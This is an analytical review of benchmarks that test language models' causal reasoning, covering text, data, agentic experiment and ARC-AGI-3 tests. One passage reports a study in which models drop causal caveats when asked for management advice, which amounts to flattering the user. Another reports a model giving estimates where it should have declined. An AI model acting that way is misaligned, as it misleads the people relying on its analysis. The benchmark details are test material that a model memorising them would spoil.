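Generated questions state every causal link that the solver needs. In ordinary work, people have to find the links themselves, in documents that mix causes with background detail or in data tables that don't show which variables affect which. Tests built on real texts and real data come closer to what critics mean by reasoning about the world. But their answer keys depend on human judgement, and some apparent errors by models are disagreements with that judgement.

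### Drawing a causal graph from a research paper

Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, asked models to read a whole research paper and draw its causal graph. They searched open-access journals for papers with a causal loop diagram, which shows how the parts of a system affect one another, often in loops. They kept 292 of 646 candidates, each with one main diagram. Economics students converted the diagrams into lists of arrows, which served as the reference answers. A second annotator repeated this for 37 diagrams and agreed almost perfectly. This agreement shows that the students copied the diagrams accurately, but not that each diagram is the only sound reading of its paper.

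The researchers then removed the figures and any text that revealed the graph, such as a table of its arrows. On average, a paper had about 40,000 characters and its graph had 25 events and 37 arrows. The researchers told each model how many events to include but not which ones.

Another language model scored each generated graph on how many of its events and arrows were valid and how many of the reference graph's events and arrows it included. An event or arrow counted as valid if either the reference graph or the paper's text supported it. Near matches earned partial credit, and missing a central element lowered the score more than missing a minor one. The F1 score combines both measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.535, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.510.

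Claude Opus 4.5's component scores were 0.85 for the validity of its arrows but only 0.31 for finding the arrows in the reference. Across models, 85% to 90% of the arrows had some support in the text, while only 17% to 33% matched the reference. Matching arrows almost never pointed the wrong way. The models mostly drew plausible links that the text supports, rather than the links drawn in the paper.

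How much this counts against the models depends on how much of a text's graph can be worked out from the text. About 12% of the reference events appear nowhere in the text, even indirectly, so an ideal reader would also miss some. Scores were roughly half as high on the papers that mention the smallest share of their events as on those that mention the largest. The subject, the length of the text and the size of the graph affected scores much less.

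Saklad and colleagues also gave an economist one paper, about rural livelihoods in the Qinba Mountains. In the reference graph, rainfall, sunshine and arable land each affect grain output. The economist found all three causes but linked them to household income instead. Saklad and colleagues accept this as a valid, broader reading and conclude that people can do the task. The result also shows that a competent reader may draw a different graph. DeepSeek R1 did worse on the same paper. It mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left both rainfall and sunshine out of its answer, although the text describes them as basic conditions of farming.

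To find out whether the models struggled with identifying events or with linking them, the researchers gave them the names of all the reference events. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose only from 0.535 to 0.551, and the researchers concluded that causal reasoning is the main difficulty. But the first score includes credit for events and for links found in the text but not in the reference, while the second counts only links that match the reference. When the original task was also scored only on matching links, Claude Opus 4.5 got 0.297. By that comparison, supplying the names nearly doubled its score, so choosing the right events seems to be a large part of the problem. The comparison is still rough, because a language model marked one version and a program marked the other.

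Even with the names supplied, a score of 0.551 is well short of matching the reference graph. It is still far above chance, because 25 events allow 600 possible arrows and random guessing would match only about 6% of the reference. The published results only cover models up to late 2025, so current models may do better.

### Staying with the text

A model may also answer from general knowledge and ignore the passage it is given. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a test to catch this in *METER*. They took cause-and-effect pairs from news and Wikipedia passages and showed each pair, without its passage, to three strong models. They kept a pair only if none of the three identified an inherent causal link between the events. General knowledge therefore gives little help, so a model has to answer from the passage.

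The finished test has 4,145 passages. Each comes with three multiple-choice questions, one about the cause of an event, one about the effect of a new action, and one about a counterfactual. Because all three questions share a passage, a drop in scores from one type to the next cannot be due to harder passages.

| Accuracy without worked examples (%) | Finding a cause | Effect of an action | Counterfactual |
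|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| People | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The models nearly match people at finding a cause, which the passage often states outright, but they trail people by about 18 points on counterfactual questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on those questions to 77.5%, which closes only a quarter of the gap.

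The kinds of errors also differ by question type. When Gemini 3 Flash failed to find a cause, it most often chose a true but irrelevant fact. In a story about a car crash, that would mean blaming the street the car was on instead of the failed brakes. On counterfactual questions, half of its errors were claims with no basis in the passage, and another quarter contradicted the passage or the question. In another experiment, marking the relevant evidence in the prompt raised accuracy by 2.5 to 4.6 points.

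Some of the intended answers depend on unstated assumptions. One passage describes a patient whose heart muscle progressively died while a blocked coronary artery went untreated. The question is whether the damage would have been smaller if doctors had detected the blockage at the first screening. The intended answer is yes, but this assumes that the doctors would have treated the blockage once they found it. People make such assumptions easily, as their 91% accuracy suggests. A very literal model might not, and its accuracy score would not distinguish that from a failure to reason about causes.

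An earlier way to rule out recall was to use text that the models had not yet been trained on. Zhao and colleagues describe CausalProbe-2024, a test drawn from news, which asks for the most plausible cause or effect of an event. But Saklad and colleagues list August 2025 as GPT-5.2's knowledge cutoff, so models of that generation may well have been trained on the news of 2024. METER's filter does not depend on dates, although METER's passages come from public datasets that models may have been trained on.

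### Asserting causes and missing them

Models make two opposite errors about causes in a text. Zhao and colleagues call it causal hallucination when a model asserts a cause that the text does not support, and causal neglect when it fails to infer one that the text does support. Early GPT models tended to hallucinate causes. One proposed reason is that writers mark causes with words like "therefore" but seldom mention that two events are unrelated, so models see few examples of unrelated events. Very small models hallucinate causes even more. Qwen models often answer that a passage gives too little information when it gives enough, perhaps because later training made them cautious. Much of this evidence comes from old or small models, so it is more reliable on the kinds of error than on current error rates.

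Two models can have the same accuracy but make different kinds of errors. Suppose a test contains 50 pairs of events with a causal link and 50 without. One model identifies 90% of the real links but also reports a link in 40% of the unlinked pairs. Another identifies only 60% of the real links but reports a link in just 10% of the unlinked pairs. Both get 75 answers right. If 80 of the 100 pairs had a causal link, the first model would get 84 right and the second 66, with the same error rates as before. A test of this kind should therefore report the rates of missed links and false links separately.

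A model can also be cautious or credulous depending on how a request is worded. Okumura (2026) wrote six business scenarios for *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* in which two things are correlated but the evidence cannot show that one causes the other. In one, firms that adopted AI agents hold fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

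GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered every scenario ten times under each of two framings. They were asked either for an academic examination of the data from a causal perspective or for advice on a management decision, in a form suitable for a management meeting. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or the possibility that the effect runs the other way.

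Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of answers were cautious under the academic prompt, compared with 6.7% to 18.3% under the practical prompt. Nearly all of the cautious answers under the practical prompt came from one scenario, in which the company asked how it should judge the matter. In the other five scenarios, where the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, without naming any particular problem, the cautious share rose to between 73% and 100%.

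These models can evidently name the weaknesses in such evidence. This ability, like GPT-5.2's recoveries after criticism, counts against the middle form of the critics' claim for problems of this type. But the models usually don't mention those weaknesses when a manager wants a plan, which supports the weak form.

It is less clear that helpfulness suppresses the caution. The academic prompt comes close to asking for caution, and the follow-up prompt uses much the same words. A neutral prompt that asked only what the data show would separate the effect of requesting advice from the effect of mentioning causes. Ten answers to the same prompt are not independent tests, so the result rests on six scenarios about a single subject. Claude Opus 4.7 marked all the answers. Okumura blindly re-marked 50 of them and agreed with 90% of the scores, but all 50 were Claude Opus 4.7's own answers to the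 practical prompts.

### One observational study from question to estimate

The causal graph for a data table has to come from outside the table, as in the treatment example. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) turns published studies into test questions for models. One of the studies is about whether growing up with sisters affects men's attitudes to gender roles.

The obvious comparison, between men who have many sisters and men who have few, could mislead because some parents keep having children until they get a boy. A boy with several older sisters is more likely to have parents who badly wanted a son, and they may have taught him traditional views. The parents' preference would then be a confounder, and if the survey did not record it, no adjustment could remove the bias.

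The study gets around this by using the sex of the next child born after the man, which is random. Economists call such a variable an instrument. It must change the treatment, here the share of sisters among a man's siblings, and affect the outcome only through that treatment. This means the next-younger sibling must have no special influence on a man's attitudes beyond changing the mix of brothers and sisters. No one can confirm that assumption from the data, so someone has to defend it using knowledge of families.

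The estimate is then short work. Take men with exactly two siblings, and suppose that a survey scores their support for women's rights from 0 to 100 (the numbers here are invented). If the next-younger sibling is a girl and the other sibling is equally likely to be either sex, sisters make up 75% of the siblings on average. If the next-younger sibling is a boy, they make up 25%. Suppose the men in these two groups score 58 and 60 on average. The estimated effect of having only sisters, compared with only brothers, is

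$$\frac{58-60}{0.75-0.25} = -4$$

An analyst can go wrong at any step. Someone who doesn't notice the instrument and compares men directly might get −7, because that figure includes the influence of the parents. Someone who picks the right design can still adjust for the wrong things, such as a man's political party, which his attitudes may have influenced. A bug in the code can make the division wrong. Even a correct −4 is only the local average treatment effect, which is the average effect for men whose share of sisters depends on the sex of that next child. Presenting it as the average for all men would be an identification error, even though the number is right.

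GPT-5.3 made the first of these errors on this study. It named the right treatment and outcome but proposed adjusting for recorded variables, listed no instrument and claimed an average effect for everyone.

### Identification and estimation scored apart

Sawarni and colleagues compiled 174 such questions on 139 datasets, from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. GPT-5.3 received each question with the data and a description of the variables, and could write and run Python. It had to fill in a form specifying the design, the variables and the quantity to estimate, then report an estimate. The form counted as correct only if every field matched the reference.

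GPT-5.3 chose the right general design for 81.0% of the questions but completed the whole form correctly for only 37.9%. Its estimates differed from the reference values by a median of 13.5%, and 83.3% fell within the reference's margin of error. The results vary greatly by design. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. Regression discontinuity compares cases on either side of a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won an election and those who barely lost.

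| Design | Whole form right (%) | Right design (%) | Median error of estimate (%) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 59.7 | 94.0 | 9.7 | 67 |
| Instrument | 36.4 | 86.4 | 50.1 | 22 |
| Adjustment for recorded confounders | 30.0 | 40.0 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Regression discontinuity | 11.4 | 95.5 | 21.0 | 44 |
| All, with one randomised trial | 37.9 | 81.0 | 13.5 | 174 |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the details of research design, rather than computation, limit the model's performance. They are probably right about the direction, but two repeated disagreements exaggerate the gap.

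In 28 of the 44 regression-discontinuity questions, GPT-5.3 called the quantity a local average treatment effect, while the reference calls it a conditional one. Many economists use "local" for the effect at a cutoff, so these cases may reflect vocabulary more than misunderstanding. Another 24 failures come from one textbook dataset about home visits to young children. GPT-5.3 treated it as a randomised trial, although the description never mentions random assignment. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. The model may also have been recalling the original programme, which was a randomised trial. Researchers later removed some of the treated families from the data to create a problem that needs adjustment.

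Outside those 24 cases, GPT-5.3 chose the reference design 141 times out of 150. The two disagreements together affect 52 of its 108 failed forms. Accepting its answers on both would raise the score for whole forms from 38% to at most 68%, reaching 68% only if those 52 forms contained no other mistakes. The home-visit answers would still be wrong for the data supplied.

GPT-5.3 also made errors that are harder to excuse. On two questions about parliamentary gender quotas and health spending, it adjusted for nothing, although the reference requires adjusting for five characteristics of each country. Across the test, it named the wrong treatment variable 22 times. Its estimates were worst for studies that used an instrumental variable, and half of those estimates missed the reference value by more than 50%. In the adjustment studies, it had the lowest design score but the most accurate estimates,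 so an accurate estimate is poor evidence that the model could justify it.

GPT-5.3 is the only model in the published results, and OpenAI has released several stronger ones since.

### Knowing when no estimate is possible

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) uses invented data to avoid disputes about the correct answer. A program creates a causal graph, attaches equations to it and generates a table of data. A language model turns the graph into a story, and an automated audit checks the story against the graph. An agent then gets the story, the data and a command line without internet access. Some tables replace important variables with noisy measurements of them to make the analysis harder. When the graph does not identify the effect the agent is asked about, the agent gets credit only if it declines to estimate that effect.

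In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil erodes. Any regression of erosion on irrigation will produce a number, but without further assumptions no method can recover irrigation's average effect on erosion across all farms.

Each agent had three attempts on an exam of 100 tasks whose make-up follows real datasets. About 34 tasks had answers that were either right or wrong, including decisions to abstain, and 39 required numerical answers. Numerical error is measured relative to the scale of the quantity.

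| Model | Right-or-wrong tasks passed (%) | Passed in all three runs (%) | Median numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 94.1 | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4 | 76.5 | 0.186 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 70.6 | 0.223 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7 | 67.6 | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8 | 64.7 | 0.080 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6 | 61.8 | 0.103 |

Claude Fable 5.1's figures understate its ability, because its provider's safety filter blocked some of the tasks and a missing answer on a right-or-wrong task counts as a failure. There are only 34 right-or-wrong tasks, so each is worth about three points, and the difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 is not meaningful.

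GLM 5.3 was as accurate as GPT-6 Astra with numbers but failed more than a quarter of the right-or-wrong tasks. GPT-5.5 did better on those tasks but had nearly three times the numerical error. Evidently, a model can be good at computing an effect without being as good at deciding what the graph permits, or the reverse. GPT-6 Astra is good at both, which is strong evidence against the middle form of the critics' claim in cases where the story supplies the causal structure. As with CLadder, the generator is public, so future models could learn its patterns.

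The agent learns from the story that soil permeability matters and that nobody measured it. In the study of sisters, by contrast, the analyst has to think of the parents' preference for a son without any prompting. GPT-6 Astra's 96% therefore does not show that it would find the confounders in a real dataset.

The irrigation story has the same causal structure as the study of sisters, with the subsidy as the instrument. Yet by Leban and colleagues' definition, an agent asked for the average effect across all farms should abstain, while Sawarni and colleagues' reference answer is to use the instrument and claim an effect only for the people it influences. The two answers are compatible because they concern different quantities. A model that always abstained when it found a hidden confounder, or always used an instrument, would fail one of the two tests.

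### The same model inside a fixed workflow

A good procedure can make a weaker model far more reliable. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes oci-agent, a tool that analysts at Netflix use. A person first writes a plan that names the treatment, the outcome and the likely confounders. The model then runs a prepared notebook of statistical code and writes a critique of the results. It also checks whether the treated and untreated groups are similar enough to compare.

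The team tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten synthetic datasets with known true effects. It recovered the true effects in nine of them when it used the full workflow, but when it was given only a prompt, its estimates did not correlate with the true effects.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt contained the plan, a few rows of data and the location of a file the model could not open. No statistician could have estimated the effect from that. The result does show that the model gave numbers when it should have declined to answer.

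Chou and colleagues also tried conditions in between. They pasted the full data into the prompt, let the model write and run its own code, or let it run code and also told it to use double machine learning, which uses flexible prediction models to adjust for many confounders. The full workflow was more accurate than any of these and had better margins of error.

They repeated the comparison on a study of job training. A randomised experiment had found that the training raised yearly earnings by $1,794. Economists later replaced the experiment's control group with people from two general surveys. These people differed so much from the trainees that a simple comparison makes the training appear to lower yearly earnings, by $15,205 with one survey and $8,498 with the other. A good analysis should recover the experimental figure.

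Because that figure is widely known, Chou and colleagues first checked whether the model was reciting it from memory. They resampled the data, renamed the columns and shifted the true effect up or down. When the model could see the data, its answers moved with the shift, whereas a memorised answer would have stayed the same. On the disguised data, the workflow's median error was 19% with one survey group and 52% with the other. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its own code, its error was not reliably smaller than the effect itself, even when it had instructions about the method. This is a fairer comparison than the prompt alone, and the workflow still did much better.

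The people who wrote the notebook deserve most of the credit for the estimates, because its code does the calculation. The human plan also supplies much of the identification by listing the confounders. The nine successes out of ten therefore mainly concern estimation, and they don't contradict Sawarni and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.3 is weak at choosing controls and designs.

The model's own contribution is clearer when it acts as critic. Chou and colleagues ran the notebook on 231 synthetic datasets and had the critic grade the results. It approved 192 estimates and rejected 39, and the approved ones were markedly more accurate. With the job-training data, it did not certify the harder comparison in 19 of 20 runs. The critic usefully judged when to distrust a result, but the notebook had already computed the warning signs. A fixed rule based on those signs might have sorted the estimates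 equally well, which would be easy to test.

An internal Netflix analysis shows how hard it is to assign credit outside a benchmark. The analysis tested whether a new type of entertainment makes customers more likely to keep subscribing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone ran an ordinary regression, and the workflow's estimate was a quarter as large. Early users of a new product tend to be keen customers already, and the regression probably accounted for this poorly. But the workflow also dropped customers who were very unlikely or very likely to try the product, so its estimate describes a different group. Some of the gap may reflect that difference, and the true effect is unknown for both groups.

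### When the answer key is open to dispute

Experts could reasonably reject some of the reference answers in these tests. In the study of sisters, the reference answer adjusts for the number of siblings. But parents who want a son may stop after a boy and continue after a girl, so the instrument, the sex of the next child, can affect the number of siblings. Adjusting for a variable that the instrument affects can reintroduce the bias the instrument was meant to remove. Leaving it out causes a different problem, because family size may also shape a man's attitudes. An analyst could defend either choice, but the form accepts only one.

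Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that several designs may be defensible for one dataset. They could measure the effect of this on scores by having several specialists complete the forms independently. GPT-5.3's 37.9% would be a serious failure if the specialists matched the reference on 95% of the questions, but if they matched it on 50%, most of the apparent gap would be ordinary disagreement. The test built from research papers needs the same check, with several readers drawing a graph from each text. METER already has human scores, so its 18-point gap on counterfactuals is firmer evidence of a weakness than the 0.535 score for causal graphs, at least for models of late 2025.

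The job-training data avoid this problem because a randomised experiment supplied the target estimate, so nobody has to agree on the best design. Pairing more experiments with observational studies of the same treatment would allow tests on real data with an independent answer. But such tests would score only the estimate, so a model could still pass by luck, despite faulty reasoning.

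## Testing whether a system can learn causes by experiment

The tests so far supplied the evidence in a table or passage, and the model could not ask for an observation that would settle the question. They therefore did not measure the skills an experimenter needs: noticing which explanations are still possible, choosing a trial whose outcome would differ between them, and judging when to stop.

More records of the same kind may still fit several explanations, as with the treatment table. Murphy (2026) points out in *Model Discovery Agent* that disturbing the system can distinguish between them. Researchers can also invent a new machine for every trial, so the AI is less likely to be recalling an answer, as with generated questions.

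### The blicket detector

Since 2000, developmental psychologists have used a machine called a blicket detector to study how children learn causes. It lights up or plays music when certain objects, known as blickets, are on it. The experimenter sets a hidden rule. The learner puts objects on the machine, watches what happens, and then says which objects are blickets and how they work.

Suppose there are two objects, A and B, and the machine lights up with both on it. Four explanations fit.

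| Explanation | A and B together | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A works | on | on | off |
| Only B works | on | off | on |
| Either is enough | on | on | on |
| Both are needed | on | off | off |

Repeating the first trial would teach the learner nothing, because the result is the same in every row. If the learner already knows that both objects are blickets, only the last two rows remain, and testing A alone distinguishes them. The machine will light up if either object is enough and stay dark if both are needed. A learner who doesn't yet know which objects are blickets has to test B alone as well.

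Researchers measure how useful a trial was by how far it cuts the number of explanations N that still fit:

$$\text{information gained} = \log_2 \frac{N_{\text{before}}}{N_{\text{after}}}$$

Testing A alone cuts four explanations to two, which provides one bit of information. The first trial provided none. With four objects, there are 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, so the learner starts with 32 explanations.

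In earlier studies, adults who only watched a series of trials tended to assume that either object was enough to produce the effect, while preschool children readily accepted a "both" rule when the evidence supported it. Language models show the same tendency as the adults. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by GX-Chen and colleagues in which models reliably worked out "either" rules but failed on "both" rules.

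### People and models running their own trials

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this habit persists when learners choose what to test. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise the task. Each machine had four objects, two of which mattered. Half of the 102 adults had an "either" rule and half had a "both" rule. They tested whatever combinations they liked and stopped when they wished. Six language models did the same, with 48 trials per model, split equally between the rules. An answer counted as fully correct only if it gave the exact objects and the right rule.

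| Fully correct (%) | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 63 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42 | 79 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 33 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4 | 46 |

GPT-5 did better than ordinary adults on each rule. It also used about as many tests, averaging 10.4 in its successful "both" runs against 11.2 for successful adults. The size of its lead is uncertain because its 24 trials per rule cover only six arrangements of the objects, each repeated four times with the model's randomness turned down. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fall short of the best human explorers on "both" rules, but they define those explorers as people with perfect accuracy, so no model could have beaten them. Most of the other models did much worse than adults on "both" rules,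 and newer models have since replaced all six models tested.

The human results also show that it matters who runs the experiment. With a "both" rule, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched recordings of the same tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests instead, and only 12% of them identified the right objects. Planning a test evidently helps only if people then see its result.

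People and models alike found "both" rules harder than "either" rules. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, since one success with A and B together leaves several explanations open. But each rule can be worked out in four trials. With an "either" rule, a learner can test the objects one at a time. With a "both" rule, a learner can start with all the objects on the machine and leave out a different one on each trial, because the machine goes dark exactly when the missing object is needed. Adults typically began with single objects, which suits an "either" rule but never lights the machine under a "both" rule. At least part of the extra difficulty therefore comes from where learners choose to start.

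Stopping early also hurt performance. Adults with a "both" rule averaged 9.6 tests overall and 11.2 when they succeeded, which implies that those who failed ran only about six.

Alderete and colleagues at the company Amigo AI made the task harder by changing the rule partway through. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a plan with explicit stages and a monitor that checked for signs of a change. The plan accounted for 94% of the gain in accuracy, while the monitor kept the model from settling on the outdated rule. But when the monitor detected a change, it sent the model a message stating that the rule seemed to have changed, so the designers had supplied the idea the model most needed to come up with itself. The two aids did not reliably help when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time.

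### Right predictions, wrong mechanism

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the on/off rule with hidden equations. The agent studies crystals with properties such as temperature, conductivity and resonance frequency, and a program generates a new causal graph and new equations for every episode. The agent reads some earlier measurements, changes the properties of one crystal and observes the effects. It then predicts the resonance frequency of a second crystal whose other properties it can see. At each step it writes down its current causal graph and its equation for frequency, so the researchers can score its account of the mechanism separately from its prediction.

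On graphs with six variables, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, but its graphs had an F1 score of only 0.47 for matching arrows. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 score rose to 0.80.

A small example explains how a wrong graph can give right predictions. Suppose that temperature raises conductivity, and that

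$$\text{frequency} = 5 + 2 \times \text{conductivity}$$

An agent that knows only this equation can predict the second crystal's frequency perfectly from its conductivity, even if it wrongly believes that conductivity drives temperature. The mistake shows only if someone heats the crystal and asks what happens to the frequency, because the agent would say that it stays the same.

Yang and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction does not establish that an agent has found the mechanism. They are right, but the 0.47 is weaker evidence about the agent than it seems. Predicting one property from other visible ones is a question of association in Pearl's sense. Records alone often cannot determine the direction of an arrow, just as three graphs fitted the same correlations in the Corr2Cause example, so any method might have drawn some of these arrows wrongly. The rise to 0.80 is more informative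 because it means that GPT-5.2 used interventions to recover structure that observation had left open.

Matching the true graph may also be too strict a standard. Murphy instead scores predictions about new experiments, because different mechanisms can predict the same results even under intervention. CausaLab could do the same by asking what would happen to the second crystal if its temperature changed. An agent with the arrow backwards would still fail, but the test wouldn't penalize a graph that differs from the true one and makes the same predictions.

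GPT-5.2 did worse on larger systems. With seven variables, its predictions were right 64% of the time and its graphs contained nearly five errors on average. The smaller GPT-5-mini had trouble with curved relationships. When the researchers kept the graphs fixed and replaced straight-line equations with quadratic ones, its accuracy fell from 48% to 24%. It was still about as good at finding the arrows, but worse at working out the quantities.

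The researchers also gave GPT-5-mini the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it pick its own. On four-variable graphs, its predictions improved from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. The supplied results helped it fit the equation for frequency but not learn how the other properties were connected.

### Stopping before the evidence fits

In CausaLab, an agent may run up to 12 interventions on a four-variable graph. Agents typically left about half of this budget unused whether they succeeded or failed, so stopping early was not a mistake in itself. Successful runs mostly ended with equations that agreed with the agent's own measurements, while failed runs ended with equations that contradicted them.

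An agent in that position has everything it needs to detect the error. Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checks its hypothesis against all its data before answering, and accuracy on four-variable graphs rose from 48% to 60%. That is six more correct answers on 50 tasks, which could be chance. The contradictions in the failed runs are better evidence than this gain that agents commit to a theory without checking it. Raising the budget brought only modest gains.

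### Finding a repair that works

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to act on what it learns. In the main part of the test, published in October 2026, the output of a greenhouse, data centre, hospital ward or similar system has dropped. The agent has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. In each experiment, it can either measure 400 units as they run or set any of about 25 controls on a new batch of 400.

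Some controls act on the cause, while others relieve a symptom, do harm or do nothing. The program assigns these roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little. Each system also contains a trap for anyone who relies on correlations. In one type, the helpful control looks harmful in the records, as a fertiliser would if growers gave it mainly to sick plants. In another, a control improves the reported output but not the true output.

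Chen and colleagues test the agent's recommended fix in a simulation of the hidden system. The fix must achieve at least 90% of the improvement from the best fix found by a computer search. The agent must also explain the causes, and a run is accepted only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

Over three runs on 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra had 43% of its runs accepted, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model stayed below 4%. The order of the top models is approximate because GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs.

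The experiments on record show how far each investigation got. These figures come from each model's first run.

| Share of systems (%) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause | 94 | 91 | 59 | 57 |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89 | 87 | 44 | 54 |
| Ran a fix that works | 50 | 44 | 39 | 6 |
| Recommended a fix that works | 50 | 50 | 39 | 2 |
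| Also explained the causes | 41 | 43 | 17 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra nearly always found a relevant control, but in about half of the systems it never found the right dose or the second control that the fix also needed. Claude Opus 5.5 often failed to test a relevant control on its own, and its performance dropped further when it had to explain why its fix worked. Across all twelve models, agents that had run a working fix went on to recommend it 95% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding one. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems in which the fault had two independent causes.

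In a second part of the test, agents can also gather data, but they are told which cause and effect to examine or which decision to make. With the most structured agent design, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90% of the main tasks right and GPT-6 Astra got 41%. GPT-6 Astra did better on repairs, fixing 53% of systems while Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed almost none. This reversal supports the idea that investigating a system requires something that answering a stated question does not. The reversal is probably smaller than it looks, because agents had only four turns per question and GPT-6 Astra scored 77% with a simpler design.

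Every model looks less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Chen and colleagues wrote a procedure that measures one batch, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with output and then tests them in turn. It fixed 51% of systems, close to GPT-6 Astra's 53%, while choosing controls at random fixed 13%. The procedure runs experiments rather than only matching patterns, but it has no understanding of the system. A model that fixes half of these systems may therefore be doing little more than methodical trial and error. A model's explanations are better evidence of causal reasoning than the share of systems it fixes, because the procedure explained the causes poorly.

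The procedure also had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. The agents saw only their latest result and their notes from the previous turn, unless they ran code on the stored data. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra its full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, but GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve. For some models, then, poor note-taking explains part of their apparent weakness at investigating.

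### ARC-AGI-3

Memory matters even more in ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid and can take a few actions, but gets no instructions. It has to try the actions to learn what they do, work out the goal from sparse feedback, and use what it has learned in later levels that add new rules. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

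The score depends on how many actions a player needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. A high score is therefore hard to reach. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only about 48% on the public games.

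ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 runs by two early models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but never worked out how the whole game worked. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours paint. It never combined these findings to aim the container and paint the target pattern.

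The models also mistook new games for older ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted actions following rules that did not apply.

The remaining pattern was winning a level without learning why. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleports the character. The game was about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level was easy enough to win without knowing this. On the second level, the model clicked on each target in turn and never recovered. As with the CausaLab agents that predicted the frequency correctly from a wrong graph, success hid the mistake until the situation changed.

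The two models also failed in opposite ways. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a false theory, whereas GPT-5.5 often named the right idea and then moved on to others. The finding about GPT-5.5 is slightly less certain because its scored runs did not include its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to study the model in a different mode.

### From below 1% to 62.7%

Scores rose quickly after the test came out in late March 2026. When the analysis of the 160 runs appeared, every frontier model still scored below 0.6%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8% by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded it, and the blogger thezvi describes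 the newer model in *AI #197* as the latest frontier model.

Within six months of the low spring scores, at least some language models could learn unfamiliar rules by acting, so those scores did not prove a lasting inability.

GPT-6 Astra also kept notes on the games that were more precise and compact than similar notes ARC Prize had seen from other models. It used its own shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote programs to plan its moves in a maze game. One of them compared its predictions with what it observed, which is much the same check that CausaLab's failed runs lacked.

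### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra has a second score on ARC-AGI-3, 99.9%, from a different harness that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off.

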